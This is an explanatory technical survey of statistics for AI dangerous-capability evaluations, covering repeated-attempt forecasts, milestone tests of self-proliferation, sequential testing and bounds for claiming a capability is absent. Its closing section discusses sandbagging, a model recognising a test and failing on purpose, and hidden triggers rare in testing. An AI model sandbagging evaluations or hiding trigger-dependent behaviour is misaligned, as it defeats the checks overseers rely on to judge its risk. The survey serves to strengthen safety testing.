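In the Beta(0.37, 36.63) example, about a third of the tasks have a success rate below one in 1,000. If those tasks were impossible and nothing else changed, the average number of tasks solved in a test with 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks would fall by less than one, which is too little to notice. But the true pass@1,000 would fall from 71% to 64%, and the true pass@10,000 from 88% to 67%.

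Kazdan and colleagues tested this in a simulation where half the tasks had p = 30% and the other half were impossible. With equal allocation, forecasts for 1,000 attempts were too high and improved slowly as the budget grew, because too few attempts went to the impossible tasks. Adaptive allocation corrected the error much faster. They also tried a version of the model that allows success rates of exactly zero. This removes the assumption that every task is solvable, but distinguishing impossible tasks from very hard ones still depends on the data.

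If no attempt at any task in the test succeeds, the error goes the other way, and the forecast can be too low. The maximum-likelihood parameters then put all success rates at or near zero, so the forecast is zero for any number of attempts. Safety testers would most like a forecast in this situation, but the method's forecast is uninformative. The upper confidence bound on the success rate better reflects the uncertainty. After 100 failures at a task, it is about 3%, and a success rate that high would make at least one success in 1,000 attempts almost certain.

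### Few tasks and an assumed shape

Forecasts also need enough tasks to show how success rates vary between them. The main experiments used between 100 and 200 tasks, whereas OpenAI's cyber range has 15 scenarios and AISI's published results come from a few ranges. Feng and colleagues show that the variance of the estimated parameters is inversely proportional to the number of tasks. In a simulation with 159 tasks, they found that 50 attempts per task gave almost as good an estimate as 1,000.

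That second finding makes small tests look better than they are. The simulated success rates came from a beta distribution, so the method only had to estimate two numbers. On real tasks, the shape of the distribution is also uncertain, and extra attempts might reveal that the assumed shape is wrong. Schaeffer and Kazdan, each the first author of one study and a coauthor of the other, reached different conclusions about the shape in the two studies. In the earlier study, they needed a third parameter to cap the success rate, because on many test sets no task had a rate above 1% or 10%. In the later one, they found that this parameter did not improve predictions.

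Nobody has checked these forecasts at the scale that matters most to large developers. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that records of 10,000 attempts cannot reliably measure success rates below one in 10,000, and companies may need to know about far lower rates. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many requests as they started with. They expect the method to work for billions of requests, but that would mean extrapolating well beyond the range in which they could compare forecasts with results.

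An exponent fitted to one model may not apply to its successor either. The Pythia exponents rose steadily with model size, from 0.19 to 0.37. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) derives the exponent mathematically for a simple linear model. In that model, the exponent rises with the amount of training data and then levels off at a limit set by the difficulty of the tasks. Real language models are much more complicated, but the result is a reason not to reuse an old exponent for a new model. If the new model's exponent is higher, the model will gain more from repeated attempts than the old forecast suggests.

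### Attempts that learn from earlier failures

All of these methods assume that conditions stay the same from one attempt to the next. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that reflect on their mistakes, repair code after seeing an error message or adapt their requests to earlier refusals. Jones and colleagues assume that later requests are the same kind as those tested, and they note that real adversaries may adapt.

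A forecast can be far too low if the attacker learns from failed attempts. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure raises the chance for the next attempt by 0.1 percentage points. Fifty attempts then have a 73% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 5% if the rate had stayed at 0.1%. A tester who started every attempt afresh would measure the 0.1% correctly, but more such attempts would never reveal the improvement. To measure it, the tester would have to let the system keep its notes from one attempt to the next and treat the whole series as a single attempt.

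## Testing a long task step by step when no full success is seen

Forecasts from repeated sampling don't work when no attempt at any task succeeds. Testers can instead divide a long task into steps and test each step separately. Researchers at Google DeepMind did this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024) when they tested agents for self-proliferation, which includes skills such as acquiring resources and setting up their own infrastructure.

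In their milestone method, the testers choose intermediate steps that the agent must pass in a fixed order. They start the agent several times from a prepared state at each milestone, as if it had already passed all the earlier ones. Then they multiply the success rates:

success rate of the complete task = p1 × p2 × … × pk,

where k is the number of milestones and each factor is the probability of passing one milestone from its prepared state. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain that the prepared state can come from a human-written solution, as it did at DeepMind, or from the agent's own successful attempts at the previous milestone. Unlike the average step counts from AISI's cyber ranges, the method also tests steps that the agent never reaches by itself.

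DeepMind's task "Implement paper" had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided attempts at each milestone. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's reported upper bound on the success rate of the complete task was below 1 in 2,700. Getting a bound that low from complete attempts would take about 10,000 failures in a row, whereas DeepMind used forty short attempts per model.

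Suppose the true success rate is 10% at each of four steps, so a complete attempt succeeds one time in 10,000. Forty complete attempts would have a 0.4% chance of producing a success. Ten attempts at each step would have a 98.5% chance of producing at least one success, which would show that the agent can do part of the task. But they would have only an 18% chance of producing a success at every step, and if any step has no successes, the product of the observed rates is zero.

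The method also gives more precise estimates. Højmark and colleagues prove that multiplying the step rates gives a lower variance than counting successes in the same number of complete attempts, provided that the milestones are necessary steps. In the same example, the standard error would be about two-thirds of the true rate with 100 attempts at each step, compared with five times the true rate even with 400 complete attempts.

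### Credible bounds and confidence bounds

DeepMind's figure is a 97.5% credible bound, meaning that the success rate of the complete task has a 97.5% probability of lying below it. The calculation starts from a prior that treats every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely at each step. It updates this prior with the ten failures, then combines the four resulting distributions into one for the complete task.

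A confidence bound needs no prior. It is the highest product of step success rates among all combinations that would have given forty failures at least a 2.5% chance. The product is highest when the rate is 8.8% at each step, which gives a bound of about 1 in 16,600. Multiplying four separate confidence bounds of 31% is simpler but far too cautious, because it assumes that the testers were very unlucky at all four steps at once.

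| Calculation from the same forty failures | 97.5% upper bound for a complete attempt |
|---|---|
| Four separate confidence bounds, multiplied | 1 in 110 |
| Credible bound with uniform priors | Below 1 in 2,700 |
| Joint confidence bound | 1 in 16,600 |

The credible bound is higher than the joint confidence bound because it also gives some weight to combinations of rates under which forty failures would have been less than 2.5% likely. Each of these combinations is implausible, but with four unknown rates there are so many that together they raise the bound.

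Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that a credible bound depends on the prior and, unlike a confidence bound, doesn't guarantee a limit on how often testers will be wrong that holds for all true step rates.

That prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely at each of the four steps, implies before any testing that the complete task probably has a success rate below 3%. The 97.5% credible bound starts at 34%, and with ten steps it would start at 0.8%. A tester could therefore lower the bound just by dividing the task into more steps. A confidence bound, by contrast, is always 100% when there are no data.

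### Measuring how much help an agent needs

When an agent can't pass the milestones, DeepMind turns to expert best-of-N, in which a person helps the agent and the testers measure how much help it needed. At each step, the model proposes N possible actions, and software sorts them by the probability the model assigned to each. An expert reads down the list and chooses the first action that seems likely to make progress.

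If the expert chooses proposal number i, the method counts this as log2(i(i + 1)) bits of help and multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). The factor is 1/2 for the first proposal, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These factors sum to 1 over an infinite list, so they form a valid probability distribution, but they need not be related to how often the model would choose a good action by itself.

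The factor for each step is never above 1/2, even when almost any action would work. If an expert accepts the first proposal ten times in a row, the estimated success rate is 1 in 1,024, although the agent may have needed no help. Højmark and colleagues compare the method with importance sampling, a standard technique that makes rare events more common in a simulation and then corrects for the change. The right correction is the probability of an action without the expert divided by its probability with the expert, which is close to 1 for an easy step.

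They also argue that no formula can convert bits of help into a reliable success rate. Adding a trivial step to a task, such as printing a message at the end, adds at least one bit without making the task noticeably harder. With enough trivial steps, an easy task will need as many bits as a hard one, so a formula would give both the same success rate.

### Comparing the estimates with measured success rates

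Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for direct measurement. The tasks included running code, solving puzzles and analysing data, and each had two to eight milestones. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the older GPT-3.5 four. The agents made 100 complete attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, with every later milestone starting from one of the agent's own successes at the previous one. The researchers ran the expert method three times per task, with 16 proposals for each action.

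They graded the complete attempts in two ways. Under strict grading, the agent had to submit the right answer to every milestone in the right order. Under the other method, only the final answer mattered.

| Task | Measured, strict grading | Milestone estimate (97.5% upper bound) | Measured, final answer only | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 1% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 3% | 0.8% |
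| Debugging a program | 30% | 36% (45%) | 40% | 5% |
| Marathon pace | 20% | 18% (23%) | 25% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 67% (75%) | 76% | 14% |
| Secret Santa | 38% | 32% (40%) | 48% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 39% (48%) | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 73% | 77% (84%) | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci square | 27% | 25% (33%) | 29% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 56% (65%) | 91% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95% (97%) | 96% | 0.4% |

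Under strict grading, the milestone estimates were mostly close to the measured rates. Only the agent-script task had a measured rate outside its estimated interval, with one success in 100 attempts against an upper bound of 0.3%. This is weak evidence of an error, because a true rate of 0.3% would produce at least one success in 100 attempts 26% of the time.

When only the final answer counted, the measured rate was above the upper bound for seven of the ten tasks. Some of these differences are small. On the Collatz and marathon tasks, for example, the measured rates exceed the bounds by two percentage points or less, and their standard errors are about four points. But luck can't plausibly explain the differences on the scavenger hunt, food sales and freon tasks.

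The milestone method underestimated these rates because it counts only one route to the goal. An agent can succeed without following the milestones if it completes the steps in a different order. On the freon task, 33 more attempts in 100 succeeded when the graders ignored the intermediate answers. Højmark and colleagues had deliberately chosen tasks with a natural order, which should have favoured the method. They expect larger errors on open-ended tasks such as debugging a large program, where there may be several sensible places to start.

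The expert estimates were below the measured final-answer rate on every task and correlated only weakly with it. GPT-3.5 completed the doubling task, which has eight trivial steps, in 96% of attempts. The expert estimate was 0.4%, or about 1 in 256, which is what the formula gives when an expert accepts the first proposal eight times. The averages left out failed runs, and counting those runs as zero would have lowered them further.

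The experiment is only a limited check on DeepMind's result. Its lowest measured rate was 1%, so it does not test an estimate as low as 1 in 2,700. Its agents also started each milestone from their own earlier work, whereas DeepMind used states that people had prepared.

Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for better methods in the statistics of rare events. Two papers apply such methods to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which gives every sample a score and treats a score above some high threshold as the rare event. The algorithm discards the lowest-scoring samples, copies the others, varies the copies at random and repeats these steps until the samples reach the threshold. The estimated probability of the event is the product of the shares of samples that survived each round. *Quantifying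 Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a related technique, subset simulation, to search for prompts that lead to increasingly severe responses.

Like the milestone method, both methods multiply conditional probabilities, but they use levels of a score instead of steps ordered by a person. For an agent on a long task, testers would need a score that measures progress along any route, including ones they had not thought of. Such a score may be as hard to design as a good list of milestones.

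### What a failed attempt erases

DeepMind's bound applies to one complete attempt, but an attacker can run a campaign of many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk from a campaign depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. They measure a campaign by B, the number of single-step attempts.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all k steps in a row. A run of k successes can end at any of B − k + 1 points in the campaign, and each such run has probability p^k if every step has success rate p. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most (B − k + 1) × p^k. When B is large and success is still unlikely, this is close to

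B × p^k.

If the agent keeps the progress it has made, it needs only k successes anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, so the chance of completion, while it is small, is close to

(B × p)^k / k!.

Doubling the number of attempts at a four-step task doubles the risk if every failure restarts the task, but multiplies it by sixteen if the agent keeps its progress. For example, with a success rate of 8.8% per step, which is still compatible with DeepMind's forty failures, a campaign of 100 step attempts would have less than a 1% chance of success if every failure restarted the task and a 98% chance if the agent kept its progress.

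Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used DeepMind's record to calculate how long a campaign could be before its chance of success might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure restarts the task, the limit is 185 step attempts, found by a computer search over all possible step rates. A simpler version of the calculation gives 169. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10, a quarter of the number of attempts the testers had made with each model.

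The table gives the results for other numbers of failures, using the simple calculation for the restart case.

| Failed attempts at each of four milestones | Longest campaign if every failure restarts the task | Longest campaign if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests per milestone from 10 to 20 allows a campaign 14 times as long if every failure restarts the task, but less than twice as long if the agent keeps its progress. In the second case, testers have to run more attempts than the attacker to support even this modest claim. For a campaign of a million step attempts and a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, they would need about 1,200 failures in the first case and about 16 million in the second.

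In many real tasks, a failure undoes only some of the agent's progress. An agent that loses its connection, for example, may have to redo the last few steps but not the whole task. By the same counting argument, a single save point after the second of the four milestones would shorten the permitted campaign from 169 step attempts to 20. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that when a task has save points, testers should concentrate on the longest stretches without one, because a persistent agent will almost certainly get through the short ones.

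An attacker may be able to keep the progress from each successful step, which is the more dangerous case. A stolen password often still works the next day, and someone who controls the agent can save its files and conversation after each success and restart from there. The testers do much the same thing when they prepare a starting state for each milestone. The longer limit of 185 attempts therefore applies only if something outside the attacker's control erases the progress, such as defenders who remove the intruder after every failed step.

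### Prepared states and the agent's own work

Both limits assume that an agent succeeds at least as often from the prepared states as it would from the states it reaches in a real campaign. The failed runs can't be used to test this assumption, because the agent never reached any of the later milestones by itself.

The best evidence on this assumption comes from ordinary programming. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 100 chains of related bugs to fix, 304 bugs in total. The models fixed 58.9% of bugs on average when the researchers installed the correct fixes for all earlier bugs before each new one, but 36.5% when the models had to build on their own earlier fixes. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores above 80% when agents attempted software milestones separately, but no agent scored above 38% when it continued from its own work.

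These comparisons exaggerate the problem for the milestone method. In both studies the agents carried on after mistakes, so later tasks often started from broken code. The milestone method measures only how an agent does after passing every earlier step. The share of chains in which every fix succeeded is a closer comparison. Jin and colleagues found a much smaller difference in that share, which was 20.0% when tasks started from correct states and 17.0% when they started from the models' own work.

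Work that passes a test can still cause trouble later, for example if the agent changed files it should have left alone. A long history can also distract a model. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models kept going longer when they could see only their most recent turns, and therefore fewer of their own past errors.

If a clean start helps the agent, the measured step rates will be too high and the bound will be too cautious, which is acceptable in a safety test. Measuring rates that are too low is more serious, and this could happen because an agent that has found its own way into a network may have learned things that a human-prepared state leaves out. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, when it kept summaries of its earlier work, completed 25 chains from its own fixes and 23 from the correct ones. They suggest that a correct earlier fix can leave useful context for the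 next one, although a difference of two chains could easily be luck.

In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the product of the step success rates with the success rate of complete attempts. If an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the product is 41%. If it completes the whole task only 10% of the time, something about the longer run is lowering its success rate. If it completes the task more than 41% of the time, it may be recovering from errors or using feedback that the separate tests left out.

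They also warn that an agent might solve one step in a valid way that is incompatible with the state prepared for the next. The measured success rates would then belong to different routes, and their product would not describe any possible complete attempt.

This check needs some complete successes, because an observed rate of zero gives no useful comparison. Testers could check the same milestones with a stronger model that sometimes finishes the task, but good agreement for that model doesn't guarantee it for the weaker one.

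### When steps share a hidden cause of success

Multiplying the step rates also assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely, beyond putting the agent in the right place to attempt it. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of settling on a good plan at the start of a run, and it passes every step with the plan and fails every step without it. Testers who start a new run at each milestone will measure a success rate of about 5% per step. With four milestones, the product is 1 in 160,000, even though a complete attempt succeeds 5% of the time.

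This agent would fail all forty step attempts in 13% of tests. In those tests, DeepMind's calculation would give a bound below 1 in 2,700, even though the agent completes the task one time in twenty. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a two-step version of this example to show why their own limits require a cap on the success rate after every possible history, not only on average. An agent that learns from its failures can also violate this condition.

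Without an assumption about how the steps are related, the forty step attempts give an upper bound on the success rate of about 9%, no lower than forty complete attempts would give. Lowering that bound to 1 in 2,700 or 1 in 16,600 therefore depends entirely on an assumption that can't be tested with the forty failures.

Repeated runs of the same task may not be independent. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which every run in a set had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This may be partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao adds that runs launched together can also succeed or fail together because they share infrastructure, so he compares runs from different batches to reduce this problem.

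Using different batches would not remove a cause that arises within a single run, such as a good plan. Testers could look for such a cause by letting the agent continue after it passes a milestone and comparing its success rate at the next milestone with the rate from a prepared state. A higher rate among the continuing runs would mean that the product is too low, either because of a shared cause or because the agent's own state was more useful than the prepared one. This test works only if the agent passes some milestones, and neither Gemini model passed any.

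## When a report may claim that a capability is absent: two proposals from 2026

DeepMind's milestone test produced an upper bound on a success rate, but safety reports often make a simpler claim, such as that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on capabilities. Two papers from 2026 are less pessimistic and examine which claims a given number of failures can support.

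### Absence as a hypothesis test

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper on the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treat absence as a one-sided test. The testers choose a threshold, p0, and start from the assumption that the true success rate is at least that high. They may claim that the rate is lower only if their record would be improbable under that assumption. For k successes in n attempts and a 5% error level, the condition is

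probability of k or fewer successes in n attempts, if p = p0, ≤ 5%.

With no successes and a threshold of 1%, this gives the familiar 299 attempts. Whoever claims absence must now prove it, so a test that is too small leaves the claim unsupported instead of giving a reassuring result. Thirty attempts with no successes support only a claim that p is below 9.5%. Most of the tests described so far could not have supported a claim of "below 1%" whatever their results.

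The test can also allow a few successes if it runs longer. Power here is the probability that the testers can claim a rate below 1% when the true rate is lower.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Power if p = 0.1% | Power if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

A model with a true rate of 0.1% would fail the shortest test about a quarter of the time because of an unlucky success. Allowing one success makes this much less likely, but then the report can claim only that the model succeeds less than one time in a hundred, not that it is unable to do the task.

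Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Their abstract does not name these evaluations. The finding also depends on which threshold each claim is taken to imply, because an evaluation too small for a 1% threshold may be large enough for a 10% one.

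### Stopping early

A fixed test runs to its planned end even when the answer is clear much earlier. In a sequential test, the testers check the results after every attempt and stop once the evidence for one answer is strong enough. *Most Powerful Test Sequences with Early Stopping Options* (2021) traces the idea to a two-stage design by Dodge and Romig, and describes later work by Bartky as a forerunner of Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the test that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use.

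Wald's test compares two success rates through the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record under one rate divided by its probability under the other. Suppose the testers want to distinguish 5% from 1%, with at most about a 5% chance of error each way. They stop when the record is 0.95/0.05, or 19, times as probable under one rate as under the other. Each failure multiplies the ratio in favour of 1% by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success divides it by five. The number of straight failures needed is therefore

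ln(19) / ln(0.99/0.95) = 71.4,

which rounds up to 72. Two successes within the first eight attempts are enough to end the test in favour of 5%. A single success cancels out 39 failures, so if one occurs before the 72nd failure, the testers will need at least 112 attempts to decide in favour of 1%.

A fixed test with the same error limits takes 181 attempts and allows four successes. If the true rate is 1%, the sequential test takes about 113 attempts on average, which is 38% fewer. This is close to the reduction of up to 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give for capabilities that are truly absent. If the true rate is 5%, the average is about 80. But if the true rate is 2.5%, the average rises to roughly 165, and some tests run well past 181.

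After 72 straight failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is still 4.1%, so a decision in favour of 1% does not establish that the true rate is that low.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for checking whether a change has made an AI agent worse, uses the same test. In an example comparing pass rates of 90% and 80%, it gives an average of 34 attempts when the agent has got worse, compared with 109 for a test of fixed length. Its formula actually gives about 54, so the reduction is nearer 50% than the stated 69%. The framework also has a useful third verdict, "inconclusive", for records that support neither a pass nor a fail. That verdict would be appropriate for ten failures tested against a 1% threshold.

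Testers may stop early only if they follow a suitable rule. Suppose a company plans 299 attempts but extends the test to 473 if it sees one success, and then to 628 if necessary. Each stage would be valid by itself, but a model with a true success rate of exactly 1% would pass at one of the stages 9% of the time instead of 5%.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use methods that let testers check the results as often as they wish and stop at any time. The testers in effect bet against the assumption they want to reject, and may reject it once they have multiplied their stake by 20. This flexibility requires more attempts. For a 1% threshold, one such bet reaches that point after 332 straight failures, compared with 299 when the number of attempts is fixed in advance. A success divides the stake by ten, which takes about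 254 failures to win back.

This freedom is limited when testers keep changing what they try. Zhou and colleagues prove that if an auditor is still learning where to look, no valid procedure can reliably declare a pass before the auditor has used the planned budget, because the next idea may work. Testers can therefore get the 40% saving only after they have fixed their prompts and tools, and a run of failures before then doesn't justify stopping early.

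### Testing ten capabilities

A company that tests for ten dangerous capabilities has ten chances to clear one by luck. If each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error is about 40% when the tests are independent, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) calculates for a different kind of test. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, leaving 0.5% for each of ten. At a 1% threshold, the zero-success requirement becomes

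n ≥ ln(0.005) / ln(0.99) = 527.2,

or 528 attempts per capability instead of 299. The total rises from 2,990 to 5,280. The requirement grows slowly after that, to 757 attempts each for a hundred capabilities.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a correction based on the Simes method, which ranks the results and applies less strict limits to some of them. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), about experiments with many outcome measures, acknowledges that the Bonferroni correction is not the most powerful choice but recommends it because it is valid without special conditions.

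Whether a correction is necessary depends on the claim. If the claim is only that all ten capabilities have rates below 1%, 299 failed attempts at each are enough. If that claim is wrong, at least one capability has a rate of 1% or more, and that capability would produce 299 straight failures less than 5% of the time. The larger number of attempts is needed when a company may clear some capabilities and not others. But the claim about all ten requires zero successes on every capability, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% on each would meet that requirement only 5% of the time.

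### How far a row of failures should move belief

Kaur, in the paper from July 2026 already mentioned, asks how much more probable a zero-harm result is if the risk is acceptable than if it is elevated. Let p_u be the elevated rate and p_s the acceptable one. After n harmless responses, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n,

and multiplying the earlier odds that the risk is elevated by Λ₀ gives the new odds. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%, which is hardly any change.

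The table gives the number of harmless responses that would reduce the odds by a given factor when the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate.

| Reduction in the odds | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

If 100,000 trials is the most that anyone can run, a zero-harm result can halve the odds only when the elevated rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that below that rate, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The ceiling of 100,000 trials is an assumption, and Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons-related category has a rate below the threshold.

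This standard is stricter than Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's in one respect. A run of 2,995 failures supports a claim that p is below 0.1%, but it lowers the odds of a 0.1% success rate against a 0.05% rate by a factor of only 4.5. Even at 0.05%, there would be at least one success 78% of the time, so the run of failures is unlikely at either rate.

Kaur also finds that with 520 prompts, a zero-harm result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output when the elevated rate is above about 0.13%. This is less striking than it may appear, because above 0.27% a single harmful output also favours the lower rate. At such elevated rates, testers would expect more than one harmful output, for example about five in 520 responses at a rate of 1%.

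### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight suites of safety prompts. The paper's text names five of them.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of no harmful output if p = 1% | Same if p = 0.1% | 95% upper bound after no harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 78% | 1.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67% | 0.75% |
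| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | Under 0.01% | 12% | 0.14% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. They do worse at comparing two models. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% with XSTest to 59% with SafetyBench. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

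The audit compares sample sizes at assumed harm rates, so it doesn't measure the suites' quality. The suites also measure different things. The XSTest prompts are safe requests that a model might wrongly refuse, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

Kaur counts harmful outputs, whereas a capability test counts completed tasks. The formulas work for any event that either happens or doesn't, but a count of zero harmful outputs may reflect refusals rather than inability. A model that refuses 999 requests in 1,000 will have a harm rate of at most 0.1% even if it could have fulfilled them all. A low harm rate is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent unless the testers have removed the refusals.

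The practical number of trials changes too. A model can answer 520 prompts quickly, while GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range took 42.6 hours. If all of ten attempts fail, that can halve the odds only if the elevated rate is at least 13%. With 30 attempts, the elevated rate must be at least 4.5%.

### Elicitation as a source of power

More attempts are not the only way to strengthen a zero-success result. For any way of testing, Kaur defines q₁ as the probability that one trial succeeds if the risk is elevated, and q₀ as the same probability if the risk is acceptable. The evidence from one failed trial, measured in bits, is

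κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|,

where each bit halves the odds. Suppose a skilled team would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign by that team provides 3.17 bits and reduces the odds ninefold. About 4,400 harmless responses to ordinary prompts would be needed for the same reduction if the rates were 0.1% and 0.05%.

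A high success rate is not enough. If the team also succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable models, a failed campaign would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. This problem should be smaller for capabilities, because a model that cannot do a task will rarely appear to succeed if the grading is sound. The value of a failed campaign then depends mostly on q₁, the chance that the team would have brought out the capability if the model had it.

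All of these rates are illustrative. Kaur recommends estimating q₁ with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. The estimate is very uncertain if the team runs only a few campaigns against the control. For example, if nine of ten succeeded, the exact 95% interval for q₁ would run from 56% to 99.7%. If q₁ were at the lower end and q₀ were still 10%, a failed campaign would only halve the odds that the tested model has the capability.

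AISI's results on Zero Energy contain a control of this kind. Two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every attempt that ran to the end. The tools and budget were therefore good enough for a capable model, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative. But Sol might have needed different prompts, as AISI acknowledges. When no existing model can do a task, testers have no such control unless they build one.

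Zhou and colleagues tested what a weak search can miss by simulating a model that answered science questions less accurately in part of chemistry and comparing several ways of choosing questions. The model often passed when questions were sampled evenly across known groups. They warn that such a pass could be mistaken for evidence that the model had no weakness. A tester who knew where the weakness lay could expose it with as few as 15 to 25 questions.

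The method depends on counting trials correctly. A team that sends a model a hundred messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, has run one campaign, not a hundred independent trials. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

### Choosing the threshold

Neither proposal settles what rate is low enough. For Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, the threshold is an input. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from a decision rule,

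τ = 1 / (L × O₀),

where τ is the largest acceptable likelihood ratio, L is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and O₀ is the odds before testing that the risk is elevated. If an unsafe release is a hundred times as costly and the odds are even, τ is 0.01, and a company needs 915 failures at an elevated rate of 1%.

This makes the assumptions visible, but someone still has to choose them. A company that put the odds of elevated risk at one to ten before testing would need only 458 failures, half as many, because it was already confident that the risk was not elevated. Someone must also choose the elevated rate, which should depend on how much harm one success would do and how many attempts an attacker could make.

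*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises developers because they usually don't explain why their results, which often seem strong, indicate safety. Kaur proposes that developers register the rates and decision criteria before testing. At the least, a developer can publish the upper confidence bound, which is valid for any number of independent attempts and lets readers apply their own threshold.

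### Attempts that are not independent

Test suites often contain many variations on the same few prompts, and a model tends to respond to similar prompts in similar ways. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research. If prompts come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective sample size is approximately

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of ten, 520 prompts contain about as much information as 274 independent ones. Repeated attempts at the same agent task can be much more correlated, which lowers the effective number further.

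Reports do not always make clear what was counted. Anthropic's card for Claude 2 described harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that the results therefore put the share of prompts that draw a harmful response between about 0.3% and 3%, but do not establish the same range for the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users.

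Independent attempts still cover only the kinds of task that the testers chose. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that if a model will face several unrelated environments, the number of tests required must grow in proportion to the number of environments. The number grows far more slowly if the environments overlap enough that one set of test cases is informative about all of them.

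They also prove that, in general, no practical number of tests can rule out errors confined to a small untested part of a very large set of tasks. The same argument applies to a claim that a capability is absent, because the few tasks a model can do may all be untested. Testers could still show that the model fails most tasks of that kind, but not that it fails every one.

### A model that fails on purpose

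Both proposals assume that a model tries as hard in the test as it would for an attacker. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test, breaks this assumption. Suppose there is a probability s that a capable model would recognise the test and fail every attempt on purpose, and that otherwise it would succeed at rate p. Compared with a model that cannot do the task at all, the likelihood ratio after n failures is

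Λ₀ = s + (1 − s)(1 − p)^n.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the attempts accumulate, but the first does not. If s is 10%, no number of failures can reduce the odds more than tenfold, so a regulator who required a hundredfold reduction would need other evidence as well. Kaur reaches a similar conclusion from information theory. When one strategy governs the model's behaviour throughout a test, the total evidence from the attempts is limited, however many attempts there are.

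A positive control does not solve this problem if the model under test holds back and the control does not. The measured q₁ would then be too high, making the zero-success result seem more informative than it is.

A hidden condition can have the same effect without any intention to deceive. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on a trigger that is rare in testing but common in use. If the trigger appears in a fraction ε of test inputs, the probability that m tests all miss it is (1 − ε)^m. For a trigger that appears in one input in 1,000, this probability is 37% after 1,000 tests. The paper concludes that such cases require other safeguards, including monitoring after release and examination of the model's internals.

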